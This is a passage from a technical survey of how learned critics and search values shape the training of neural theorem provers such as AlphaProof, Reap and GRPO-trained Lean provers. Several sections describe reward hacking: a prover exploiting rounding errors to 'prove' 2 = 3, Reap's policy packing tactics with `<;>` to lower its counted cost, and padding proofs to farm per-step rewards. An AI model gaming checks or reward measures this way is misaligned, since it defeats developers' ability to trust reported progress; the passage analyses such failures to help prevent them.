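The first row follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which trains its policy to reproduce the search's choices. The critic's errors can therefore pass directly into the policy. In the two-child example, the dead child received 90 of the first 100 visits, so a policy trained on visit counts would learn to prefer it by nine to one, even though it never led to a proof.

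The first row has the lowest score in every column, tying with the second row on Equations. The critic's errors can't explain all of the low scores, since the second row used only valid proofs and still scored much lower than the third. Keeping only the shortest proofs improved every result, probably because long proofs often contain detours that the policy learns to copy. Training on the search's choices can also work well. Most of rlCoP's improvement came from a policy trained on visit frequencies.

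Lample and colleagues kept only minimal proofs for their main system. In Lean, they measured a proof's size by its running time instead of its number of steps, which discouraged the policy from relying on slow automated tactics.

### What updates AlphaProof

AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters and two outputs, a policy and a value, which share an encoder. Training gives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the value to predict is minus the number of tactics in the longest branch of the remaining proof. The search converts a prediction of T tactics into

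$$Q = 0.99^{\,T-1},$$

which is 0.91 for a proof that looks 10 tactics away and 0.61 for one that looks 50 away.

The search then applies PUCT with unusual settings, which Hubert and colleagues list in the supplement. It raises each prior to the power 1/200, so a tactic the policy considers 500 times as likely as another gets a bonus only 3% larger. The policy still decides which six tactics the search tries when it first expands a state, but the values and visit counts mostly determine the choice between them. The exploration constant starts near 0.001 and grows with the number of visits to the state, reaching about 0.03 at 100 visits and 0.27 at 1,000.

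These settings make the search slow to abandon an overrated branch. Suppose the critic estimates that an unprovable child is 10 tactics from a proof and a provable child is 50 away, and neither estimate changes. After visiting the provable child once, the search won't return to it until the parent has well over 100 visits. A training attempt starts with a budget of 250 iterations, so this one error could use up much of the budget. Hubert and colleagues raise the budget by 17% for each recent failure on the same problem, up to 16,000 iterations, which gives the search more chances to recover.

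Counting steps provides some protection. If every state in a dead branch looks 10 tactics from a proof, then from the top of the branch, a proof through a state 40 levels down looks 50 tactics long. The branch looks worse as the search goes deeper. This helps less in a wide branch, where the search can visit thousands of states without going very deep.

When a search ends, AlphaProof keeps the proof or disproof if it found one and discards a failed attempt. Each training batch takes 90% of its examples from these results and 10% from human proofs in Mathlib. For a state s and the tactic a that the accepted proof used there, the loss is

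$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + 0.001\,L_{\text{value}}.$$

The first term trains the policy to imitate the tactic. The second trains the critic to predict the return that the proof obtained from s, which is calculated by counting the proof's steps. The critic's own estimates appear in neither target and don't weight the examples, so they never enter the policy loss.

AlphaProof's critic can still affect the policy indirectly, by influencing which proofs the search finds and by changing the encoder it shares with the policy. The effect on the encoder is probably small, because the value term has a weight of only 0.001 and its targets come from accepted proofs. The critic can affect the encoder more in HTPS, where the policy and critic losses have equal weight and the soft targets contain the critic's own scores.

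AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so its critic never trains on dead ends. The critic in LeanProgress didn't train on them either, and a search that relied on it alone did badly. Hubert and colleagues don't report results for search without the critic, so it isn't clear how much the critic helps AlphaProof or how much the lack of dead ends in its training data hurts.

The Harmonic Team (2025) took a different approach in *Aristotle*, whose prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They trained its critic on states from successful proofs and on nearby states that the search either disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. Some of the states it failed to prove will be provable, but the critic at least learns to recognize likely dead ends. The team trained the policy only on proofs that the search found.

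### Exploring without a learned critic

MCTS doesn't need a critic. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) rewards the search for reaching new states. The policy writes a whole proof, the system cuts it off at the first Lean error, and the tactics before the error become a path in the tree. The search later picks a state in the tree, and the policy continues the proof from there. Each iteration gets a reward of 1 if it adds at least one new state and 0 otherwise.

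New states get harder to find as the tree grows, so an average over all visits would overrate a branch that was productive early on. Xin and colleagues therefore multiply the weight of older rewards by 0.99 at each new visit. A reward from 100 visits ago counts 37% as much as the latest one.

The table compares this search with independent sampling from the same policy on the MiniF2F test problems.

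| Proofs generated per problem | Independent sampling | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

The search makes no difference at the smallest budget but proves about six more theorems at the largest, perhaps because independent samples repeat each other more often as their number grows. Novelty search is therefore a useful baseline for a critic, since a critic that adds two or three points may only be spreading the search out. But Xin and colleagues didn't test a learned critic with this policy, so novelty search and a learned critic can't be compared directly.

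A novelty reward doesn't estimate how promising a state is, so it can't wrongly score a dead end as promising. But it also rewards pointless states if they are new. The tactic from the previous section that adds a useless assumption under a new name would earn the full reward every time.

### What averaging cannot correct

Averaging reduces errors that vary at random from state to state. If such errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 scores has a standard error of 0.02. But if the critic overrates every state in a subtree by 0.4, the average will also be 0.4 too high, however many visits the search makes. Only the exploration bonus then brings the search back to other branches, and it does so less and less often.

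Averages are also slow to fall once the scores become more accurate. In the previous section's example, best-first search left a dead subtree after expanding 85 states that scored 0.9. In MCTS, the branch needs another 85 scores of 0.1, from the states below, before its average drops to 0.5. Meanwhile, the search will have made some visits to the provable branch, which may be enough to find a short proof.

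Aristotle can remove some dead states without relying on the critic. At any state with a single goal, its search can also try to prove the goal's negation. For example, x = 0 disproves the claim that 2 + x = 5 for every x. Once Lean accepts the disproof, the search can prune the state. This only helps when the prover can find a disproof within the budget.

The size of the critic's scores matters, as it did in LeanProgress, because PUCT adds them to a bonus. Halving both values in the two-child example leaves their order unchanged, but the search returns to the provable child after four visits instead of six. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling c. A critic that understates the differences between children therefore makes the search explore more, while one that exaggerates them makes it favor the highest-scoring child more strongly.

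Lample and colleagues drew c at random for each search, from a range of 0.01 to 100. If the two values stayed fixed, the search would return to the provable child after three visits with c at 100, and after about 25,600 with c at 0.01, which is more than the largest budget of 10,000 expansions. Drawing c and the other search settings at random raised the Equations result from 73.8% to 78.1%. On Metamath, it raised the result on the test theorems by 1.2 points but lowered the result on the validation theorems by 1.2.

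### Expert iteration and its filter

HTPS, AlphaProof and Aristotle all train their policies with some form of expert iteration. The original method alternates between separate rounds of search and imitation, while HTPS updates its models continuously.

Between the search and the training there is a filter. If K(y) is 1 when the kernel accepts a proof y and 0 when it rejects it, then

$$\Pr(y \text{ enters the training data}) = \Pr(\text{the search finds } y) \times K(y).$$

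The critic affects only the first factor. The second factor is 0 for a failed proof, no matter how highly the critic scores it, so the policy is never trained to imitate that proof. The dead-end tactic `left` from the first section may waste a whole search, but it can't appear in the accepted proof as the step that solved the goal.

The first factor can still do lasting harm. Suppose the policy writes two styles of valid proof equally often, but the critic's bias makes the search four times as likely to finish the first style. If the policy learns to match the proofs found, and the bias stays the same, the first style will make up 80% of proofs after one round, 94% after two and 98% after three. The policy will then have almost lost a method that it may need for a later theorem, and removing the critic won't bring it back. The human proofs that AlphaProof and HTPS mix into their training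 data should slow this drift, although neither paper measures it.

Theorems that the search fails to prove also bias the training data, because they contribute no examples. AlphaProof gives such theorems larger budgets, but after repeated failures it selects them only a tenth as often as problems it sometimes solves. A type of theorem that the critic consistently misjudges could therefore remain rare in the training data.

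Developers can add their own filters after the kernel check. The Harmonic Team discards proofs that are too trivial. When a statement comes with an informal proof, the team also uses a judge model to discard formal proofs that don't follow it. The judge can make mistakes, but the only harm is losing valid examples, because it can't restore a proof the kernel rejected.

All of this depends on the checker. An early version of Equations used approximate arithmetic to check expressions without variables, and the model learned to exploit the rounding errors until it could prove any statement. To prove that 2 = 3, it applied the same operations to both sides until the computer rounded each to 0. These proofs passed the filter, so expert iteration would have taught the policy to produce more of them. Lample and colleagues fixed this by limiting these checks to rational numbers, which the computer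 can compare exactly. AlphaProof rechecks each finished proof in Lean and confirms that it uses only the three standard axioms, a check that would have caught the `apply?` proofs in Vamshi and Yang's audit.

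## Reap: search values that choose the training proofs

AlphaProof learns from the proof that ends each search. A prover that searches several times for the same theorem can find several valid proofs, so its developers must choose which ones it should imitate. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that uses search values to select the proofs with the lowest cost. Its search program, Reap, runs Monte Carlo tree search inside Lean. Its model, Reaper-1, has 1.7 billion parameters and solved 195 of the 244 MiniF2F test problems (79.9%) with 32 searches per problem. A separate, larger model supplies it with relevant theorems from Mathlib.

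### How a proof gets its cost

Reap counts proof steps as AlphaProof does. Each tactic counts as one step, a group of goals counts as many steps as its hardest goal, and a state's value is minus the number of steps remaining. The critic is the value head, the part of the network that predicts this value. It places the number of remaining steps in one of 32 bins.

The policy and the value head both train on verified proofs. If a proof used tactic a in state s, and the cost remaining from s falls in bin y, the loss is

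$$-\lambda_P \log \pi(a\mid s)\;-\;\lambda_V \log p(y\mid s),$$

where p is the probability that the value head gives to the correct bin. The weight on the value term fell from 0.3 to 0.05 of the policy's weight over the course of training. As in AlphaProof, the critic's predictions never enter the policy's part of the loss.

Wang and colleagues trained Reaper-1 by expert iteration in five stages, on about 25,000 competition problems. In each of the first four, the prover went through all the problems once, and the search budget doubled from stage to stage, from 512 iterations to 4,096. In the fifth, it worked through 25 smaller batches with 8,192 iterations per search and eight searches per theorem. From the fourteenth batch on, Wang and colleagues kept at most two verified proofs of each theorem, the ones whose root values were closest to zero. This adds a third factor to the filter from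 the previous section:

$$\Pr(y \text{ enters the training data}) = \Pr(\text{the search finds } y) \times K(y) \times \Pr(y \text{ is kept}).$$

Wang and colleagues choose training proofs by what they call the "backed-up" root value. They also describe the value head's training targets as backed-up, and those targets come from counting the tactics in a finished proof. If the root value is also such a count, the choice doesn't depend on any predictions. If it is the average that the search keeps for the root, the value head's predictions also affect the choice. Either way, a proof with fewer counted tactics has the advantage.

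A rule like this can change the training data quickly. Suppose each proof of a theorem has a one in ten chance of being in the style the rule selects first, all eight searches succeed, and the policy learns to reproduce the mix of styles in its training data. That style would then make up 38% of the retained proofs after one round and 92% after two. Reap's rule probably had a weaker effect. On average, only 2.3 of the eight searches in the fifth stage succeeded, and the rule changes nothing when a theorem has one or two proofs, so it acts mostly on the easier theorems.

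### Searching without the value head

To test the value head, Wang and colleagues set the finished model's predicted value to zero for every state, without retraining. The averages below cover the 193 problems that both versions solved.

| Search | Problems solved | Tactics per proof | Root value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the value head | 195 | 16.5 | −9.9 |
| Without the value head | 193 | 17.4 | −11.0 |

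A difference of two problems could easily be due to chance. Proofs were about 6% shorter with the value head, but Wang and colleagues give no error bars. The root values are smaller than the tactic counts, probably because a root value covers only the longest branch of each proof.

This test sets the critic's predictions to zero, but the search still subtracts 1 for every tactic, so it still ranks states close to the theorem higher. The test also can't measure how the value head affected training, because the policy had already learned from proofs that the value head helped to find.

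### Fewer steps, larger steps

Wang and colleagues also compared the model before reinforcement learning with the models after the fourth and fifth stages. A step here is one action the search submits to Lean, and it counts as 1 regardless of how much it contains.

| | Before | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 62.3% | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| Mean steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
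| Tactic names per step | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
| Steps containing `<;>` | 2.9% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Median time to run an action | 12.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 43.2 ms |
| Actions that Lean accepted | 58.1% | 61.3% | 35.0% |
| Actions run in all searches | 24.6 million | 18.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Total time running actions | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

The step figures come from the first proof found for each of the 151 problems that all three models solved. The final model averages 5.2 steps here but 16.5 in the previous table because that table covers every successful search on a larger and harder set of problems.

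The symbol `<;>` is a combinator, which joins tactics into a larger one. It runs the tactic on its right on every goal that the tactic on its left creates. These two proofs do the same work:

```
example (a b : Nat) : a + 0 = a ∧ b + 0 = b := by
  constructor     -- splits the goal in two
  · simp
  · simp

example (a b : Nat) : a + 0 = a ∧ b + 0 = b := by
  constructor <;> simp
```

In both proofs, Lean runs `constructor` once and `simp` twice. The first has a cost of 2, since only the longest branch counts, and the second has a cost of 1. Wang and colleagues describe this as the weakness of their cost, because the model can lower it by packing several operations into one action without reducing the computation.

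Some of the shortening was real. Multiplying the steps per proof by the tactic names per step gives a rough size for the whole proof, which fell from about 30 names before reinforcement learning to 15.5 after stage 4. The average successful search tree also shrank, from 2,368 states to 162. Between stages 4 and 5, the number of steps halved again, but the size fell only from 15.5 names to 14.6, so most of that second reduction looks like packing more tactics into each step. The count also understates the work in the later proofs, because a tactic after `<;>` is written once but may run on many goals.

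Nested proofs also became more common. The tactic `have` introduces an intermediate claim, usually with its proof written inside the same command. Before the supervised training, Wang and colleagues rewrote such commands so that the inner proof became separate actions, each penalized separately. But after stage 5, 17.5% of steps contained a nested proof, up from 1.5% before reinforcement learning.

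Wang and colleagues print two proofs that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n numbers. The stage 4 proof repeatedly rearranges the same algebra over dozens of lines. The stage 5 proof is much shorter and has a clear plan, an induction followed by a split into even and odd cases. Its last action makes that split and closes both cases with a single `<;>`. Most of the improvement in this example comes from better mathematics, and packing steps into one action contributes a little more.

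From stage 4 to stage 5, the number of actions fell by two thirds, but the total Lean time spent running them fell by only a quarter, because the average action took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.21. The final model, from stage 5, still used more Lean time than the model before reinforcement learning, which solved 43 fewer problems. Long actions also fail more often, and a failed action leaves no partial progress for the search to build on. Reap stops any action after 10 seconds, which limits how much work the policy can put into one, but an action that takes 9 seconds still counts the same as one that takes 9 milliseconds.

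### An accurate prediction of a flawed cost

Packing is a problem with what the critic predicts, and it would remain if every prediction were correct. Let c be the counted cost of finishing a proof, ĉ the value head's prediction of it, and w the computation that the proof really needs, on the same scale. Then

$$\hat c - w = (\hat c - c) + (c - w).$$

The first bracket is critic error, and the second is a flaw in the target. If the value head predicts a cost of 1 for the theorem in the example above, on the basis that the policy will write `constructor <;> simp`, its critic error is zero, but the cost is still wrong as a measure of work.

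More training data or a larger model can reduce critic error, but neither changes the second bracket. A more accurate value head would guide the search toward packed proofs more reliably. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate theirs is, but packing doesn't depend on critic error.

The kernel can't correct this either. It accepts both versions of the example, so K(y) is 1 for each, and the choice between them depends on the other two factors, which both favor a low count. Checking every proof guarantees that the policy learns only from valid ones, but it doesn't protect readability, running time or any other property that can differ between valid proofs.

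The policy imitates the chosen proofs, so it learns the preference for short proofs. Setting the value head's predictions to zero lengthened proofs by only about 6%, which suggests that most of this preference now comes from the policy.

### When the packing began

The rule that keeps two proofs per theorem can't have started the packing, because it took effect in the fourteenth batch of stage 5, after most of the change. Over the first ten batches, the median length of the actions the search tried rose from 29 to 79 characters, and their median running time from 17.2 to 40.6 milliseconds. Lean's acceptance rate fell from 50.3% to 26.9%. Once the rule took effect, the median length stayed near 94 characters and acceptance recovered to 31–32%.

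The rule may have helped the policy write packed actions that worked, or it may have had little effect. The search already favored low counts before the rule existed, and the policy was imitating the proofs the search found. Over the whole stage, the median proof went from seven steps to five while its text grew from 272 characters to 514. Each batch contained different theorems, so some of this change may be due to the theorems themselves.

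Too many things changed together to assign the effect to one cause. Stage 5 introduced smaller batches, twice the search budget and eight searches per theorem, then added the selection rule partway through. Wang and colleagues didn't train versions that changed only one of these. They also didn't train a version with a different cost, so their explanation for the packing fits the evidence but hasn't been tested directly. All the results come from a single model, and a larger one might behave differently.

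### Other ways to measure a proof

Wang and colleagues suggest including running time, the length of the generated text or the complexity of each action in the cost. Lample and colleagues measured Lean proofs by running time, which leaves little to gain from packing several operations into one action, since they take about as long either way. For Metamath they counted steps, which is safer there because a Metamath step can't contain a small program. Their comparison of ways to choose proofs didn't include Lean, though, so it doesn't show how well running time works as a criterion.

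AlphaProof has a partial safeguard. Hubert and colleagues explain that when several tactics lead to the same state, the search keeps the one with the lowest combination of text length and running time. This removes needlessly slow versions of a single step. But `constructor <;> simp` and `constructor` alone lead to different states, so the search never compares them, and AlphaProof's unit cost still rewards packing.

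*ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to rewrite valid proofs as shorter valid proofs. At inference, it can sample many candidates, keep the shortest one that Lean accepts and repeat from there. When length is measured in tokens, packing operations together saves little, because they still have to appear in the text. However, text length can understate the computation a proof needs, because a short command can start a long computation. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between a proof's length and the time Lean takes to compile it, which they attribute to short tactics that need a lot of computation.

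Their own system records how much compilation time each of its 9,237 rewriting strategies has saved on past proofs. A user who cares about speed can have the system rank the relevant strategies by that saving, while one who wants the shortest proof can omit the ranking. With this ranking, the system cut compilation time by more than 30%.

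## How a critic's score enters a policy-gradient update

Expert iteration trains the prover only on proofs that the kernel has accepted. A policy-gradient update also uses the prover's failed attempts, and each attempt needs a numerical score. If a critic supplies part of that score, its errors can affect the prover's weights without the kernel catching them.

### The update and the error inside it

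Let π(y) be the probability that the prover writes the attempt y for a given theorem. The reward R(y) is 1 if the kernel accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. Training tries to raise the average reward,

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y).$$

The weights affect π but not R, so the gradient of J with respect to the weights is the sum of R(y)∇π(y). Nobody can add this up over every possible proof. But ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over attempts that the prover writes itself:

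$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

The term ∇log π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make attempt y more likely. The update samples some attempts and moves the weights in each attempt's direction, in proportion to its reward. Since log π(y) is a sum over the tactics in the attempt, the gradient has a separate term for each tactic.

Now suppose the reward comes from a critic whose score is R(y) + e(y), where e is the critic error. The gradient becomes

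$$\nabla J + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The second term is the gradient of the average critic error, so the update raises true success and critic error together, without distinguishing between them. Only differences in error between attempts affect this term. If the error is the same for every attempt, the term is zero because the attempts' probabilities always add up to 1.

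In the "P or Q" example, let p be the probability of `left`, and let a single weight control it through the logistic function. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that weight is p(1 − p)(R_left − R_right), where R_left and R_right are the rewards for the two tactics. If the prover always finishes the proof after `right`, the correct rewards are 0 for `left`, which leads to a dead end, and 1 for `right`. At p = 0.5 the gradient is then −0.25, so the update makes `left` less likely. The critic from the first section scored the state after `left` 0.9 and the state after `right` 0.2. With these scores as rewards, the gradient is +0.175, so the update makes `left` more likely.

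### A baseline that depends only on the state

This update is noisy, so developers usually subtract from the reward a baseline b(s), an estimate of the expected reward from state s. The difference is the advantage. In PPO, the policy-gradient method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a value head produces this estimate, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

The baseline can be badly wrong without biasing the update, because its average contribution is

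$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

In the example, a baseline of 0.5 gives a push of −0.25 whichever tactic the prover samples. A badly chosen baseline of 10 gives −5 when the prover samples `left` and +4.5 when it samples `right`. The average is still −0.25, but it takes about 360 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. A bad baseline therefore requires more computation but doesn't bias the gradient.

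This argument works only because b(s) is the same for every tactic and so can move outside the sum. A critic that scores the state after `left` or `right` is not a baseline for the choice between them, because its score can differ between the two.

### A bootstrapped target

PPO normally uses the critic's values for later states as well. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give the standard formulas, which first compute an error for each step and then combine these errors from the end of the attempt backward:

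$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

Here r is the reward at a step, V is the critic, γ discounts later rewards, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Bootstrapping means using the critic's estimate V(s_{t+1}) in place of future rewards in the attempt.

V(s_t) is a baseline that depends only on the current state, so it does not bias the gradient, but s_{t+1} also depends on the tactic, so an error in V(s_{t+1}) does. In generalized advantage estimation with γ = 1, the critic's value for the state k steps ahead has a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(k−1). At λ = 1 these weights are all zero, so the advantage uses only the actual rewards and the baseline. At λ = 0 the next state's value has a weight of 1.

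If λ is 0.95 and the critic overrates only the state right after `left`, by 0.9, the advantage of `left` rises by 0.045. If the critic overrates each of the first 20 states after `left` by 0.9, the advantage rises by 0.58. As in best-first search, errors that persist through a branch do much more damage than isolated ones. PPO treats each token as a step, so the same error throughout a dead branch 200 tokens long would raise the advantage by almost 0.9.

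This bias can shrink during training because the value head also learns from the actual rewards of proof attempts. It will shrink most slowly in states that the prover rarely visits.

### A reward added at each step

A developer can also add the critic's score to the reward at every step, so an attempt's total reward depends on how many steps it has. Suppose the bonus is a tenth of the score, and the prover repeats `have h : True := trivial` under new names. If the critic gives each resulting state 0.9, each repetition earns 0.09, and twelve earn 1.08, which is more than the reward for a finished proof.

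This can happen even when the critic is accurate. If the prover has a 90% chance of finishing from each of those states, 0.9 is the correct score, and padding still increases the total reward. The PURE experiments, described in a later section, tested how summed step scores affect a language model.

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before anyone trained a prover this way. In one early case, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus for progress on every lap. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward.

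### A difference of potentials

Their solution was to reward the change in a score instead of the score itself:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Φ is called the potential and can be any function of the state, including a critic's score. Adding rewards to guide learning is known as shaping, and this kind is potential-based shaping. Over an attempt of three steps, the discounted bonuses are

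$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\gamma^2\Phi_2 - \gamma\Phi_1) + (\gamma^3\Phi_3 - \gamma^2\Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0.$$

Every score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For N steps the sum is

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The prover can't change Φ(s_0), the score of the theorem itself. If Φ(s_N) is zero, every attempt at the theorem gets the same total bonus, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

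Suppose γ = 1 and the critic gives 0.5 to the state where the prover chooses between `left` and `right`. An attempt that goes through `left` gains 0.4 on entering a state scored 0.9, then loses 0.9 when it ends. An attempt that goes through `right` loses 0.3 on entering a state scored 0.2, then loses 0.2 when it ends. Both total −0.5. Padding an attempt with moves between two states that both score 0.9 adds nothing to the total, because the score doesn't change.

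*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions under which adding a potential-based bonus to the reward preserves the best policies. The original reward must stay in place, since the guarantee covers only additions to it. The potential must not depend on which tactic the prover chose. If proof attempts can go on forever, the discount factor γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded. The critic can keep learning during training, as long as each bonus uses the old state's score from when the prover left it and the new state's score from when the prover reached it. Without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added transition reward is sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward.

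The potential must also be zero wherever an attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the worse ending earns more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

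Grześ points out that an attempt cut off after a fixed number of steps has also ended, so its last state needs a potential of zero too. Provers usually limit the length of a proof. If an attempt reaches that limit at a dead end that the critic scores 0.9, and the developer doesn't set the potential there to zero, the shaping has the same effect as adding the 0.9 to the kernel's reward.

### What an unchanged best policy leaves open

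Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem is about the best possible policy, but a training run stops after a limited number of updates. How the update uses the bonuses determines whether a bad critic does harm before the run ends.

If the update credits each tactic with all the reward the attempt earns from that point on, the bonuses from step t to the end add up to −Φ(s_t). This sum depends only on the state, so it acts as a baseline. The critic can reduce or increase the noise in the update, but it doesn't change the average update.

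Shaping speeds up learning when the learner responds to each bonus before the rest of the attempt cancels it, but a bad potential can also mislead the learner then. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora for Q-learning, which learns a value for every action in every state. Under certain conditions, shaping has the same effect as starting those values at the potential. A bad critic thus gives the learner bad starting estimates, which it has to correct from experience.

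That correction can take longer than the training run. Suppose the early updates rely on the critic's 0.9 and raise the probability of `left` to 99%. Choosing `right` is still the best policy, but only 7.7% of batches of eight attempts, or about one in 13, will include it. If the run ends before the reward for `right` corrects the mistake, the mistake stays in the prover's weights, even though the theorem held throughout.

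### The critic's score in place of the verdict

When the critic's score replaces the kernel's verdict, the update has no separate term for whether the proof actually succeeded. The invariance theorem doesn't apply to replacing the reward, which Bahrpeyma treats as a different mechanism from adding to it.

When valid proofs are rare, even a critic with a low false-positive rate can reward many invalid ones. Suppose a prover writes a valid proof in 2% of its attempts, and the critic accepts every valid proof and 2% of the invalid ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 200 are valid and 196 are invalid but accepted. Nearly half of the proofs that training reinforces are invalid, although the critic classifies 98% of all attempts correctly. Each update makes both valid proofs and accepted invalid ones more common, and the invalid ones can increase faster if they are easier to write. The EPFL experiments in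 a later section measured how far a prover drifts when a learned critic rewards it.

### GRPO and the group of eight failures

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a value head. The prover writes G attempts at the same theorem, and the method compares each attempt's reward r_i with the others. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) gives the advantage as

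$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2},$$

where μ is the group's average reward. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. GRPO also clips large changes in a token's probability and penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. These limit the size of the update but don't affect the advantages.

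*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes that when rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. If one attempt in eight succeeds, σ is 0.331. The valid proof then has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = 2.65, and each failed attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the kernel's verdicts give no gradient. This is common on hard theorems. A prover that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a theorem will fail all eight 43% of the time, and one that succeeds on 1% will fail all eight 92% of the time.

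Some developers train only on groups that contain both valid and invalid proofs. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two seven-billion-parameter provers this way in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*. They say that this filtering leaves fewer usable problems as difficulty rises, and that it may have limited the gains of their stronger prover.

A critic seems to offer a way to learn from these groups. Suppose it scores seven of the failed attempts 0.10 and the eighth 0.12, and the developer adds these scores to the kernel's zeros. Then

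$$\mu = \frac{7(0.10)+0.12}{8} = 0.1025, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{7(0.0025)^2 + (0.0175)^2}{8}} = 0.00661,$$

and the eighth attempt has an advantage of 0.0175/0.00661 = 2.65. This is exactly what a verified proof gets when the other seven attempts fail. The size of the gap makes no difference. If seven attempts tie and one scores higher by δ, the numerator is 7δ/8 and σ is √7·δ/8, so the advantage is always √7. A gap of 0.002 would give the same result. Programs usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only when the gap is about that small.

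The critic has much less influence when the kernel accepts one of the eight attempts. If the critic scores one of the seven failures 0.12 and everything else 0.10, and we add the scores to the verdicts as before, σ is 0.330. The extra 0.02 then puts that failure's advantage only 0.06 above the other failures'. In the group of eight failures, it made a difference of 3.02, about fifty times as much. The critic therefore has the most influence on theorems where the kernel rejects every attempt.

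*Part I* (2025) argues that this normalization keeps the gradient reliable when rewards are rare, because it emphasizes the differences between answers to the same question. This helps when the differences are real, but the normalization emphasizes differences caused by a critic's errors just as much. Random errors favor different kinds of attempt each time, so they mostly cancel over many groups. But if the critic consistently gives slightly higher scores to one style of failed proof, every group of failures pushes the prover toward that style.

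Omitting the division by σ would avoid the magnification. The favored failure would then have an advantage of 0.0175, compared with 0.875 for a verified proof. The same problem arises when the kernel accepts every attempt in a group, but there the critic can only favor one valid proof over another.

Potential-based shaping would not help with the eight failures, because with γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, it adds the same amount to all eight attempts, and subtracting the average removes it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that with this ending condition, every attempt that misses the goal has the same return. Its method drops the condition and gives up the guarantee to try to speed up learning. In GRPO, dropping the condition would leave each failed attempt with its final critic score, and dividing by σ would magnify the gaps between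 those scores. When each attempt gets a single reward, a critic can therefore separate failures only by breaking one of the conditions that make shaping safe.

### Rewarding tactics with Lean's own errors

Kim and Yun found another source of feedback on failed proofs. When Lean rejects a proof, it also reports which tactics caused errors. Kim and Yun turned these reports into a reward for each tactic, with no learned critic:

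| Tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Any tactic in a proof that Lean accepts | 1 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.1 |

Everything after the first error gets the lower reward, because it builds on an invalid beginning. To get a tactic's advantage, Kim and Yun subtract the share of the group's attempts that succeeded from its reward, but don't divide by σ. They add this advantage to the usual GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token, which is normally the tactic's name. The remaining tokens get only the GRPO advantage.

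If every attempt in a group fails, the GRPO advantage is zero and the tactic advantages are −0.05 and −0.1. The prover still learns something from such a group, but the advantages are small and none is positive, unlike the critic's 2.65.

Kim and Yun trained two provers with seven billion parameters, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 examples, with four attempts per theorem. They first gave the DeepSeek model extra supervised training. The table shows the share of problems solved with 64 attempts on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems.

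| Training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactic reward only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The clearest gain is for STP-Lean on MiniF2F, where adding the tactic reward to the outcome reward helped the prover solve about three more of the 244 problems. Each of those two results has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The other differences between these two rows are less than a point. With 32 attempts, the combination beat the outcome reward alone in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, so the improvement is probably real but small. Kim and Yun didn't compare their reward with a learned critic, because they knew of no large set of labelled Lean steps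 to train one on.

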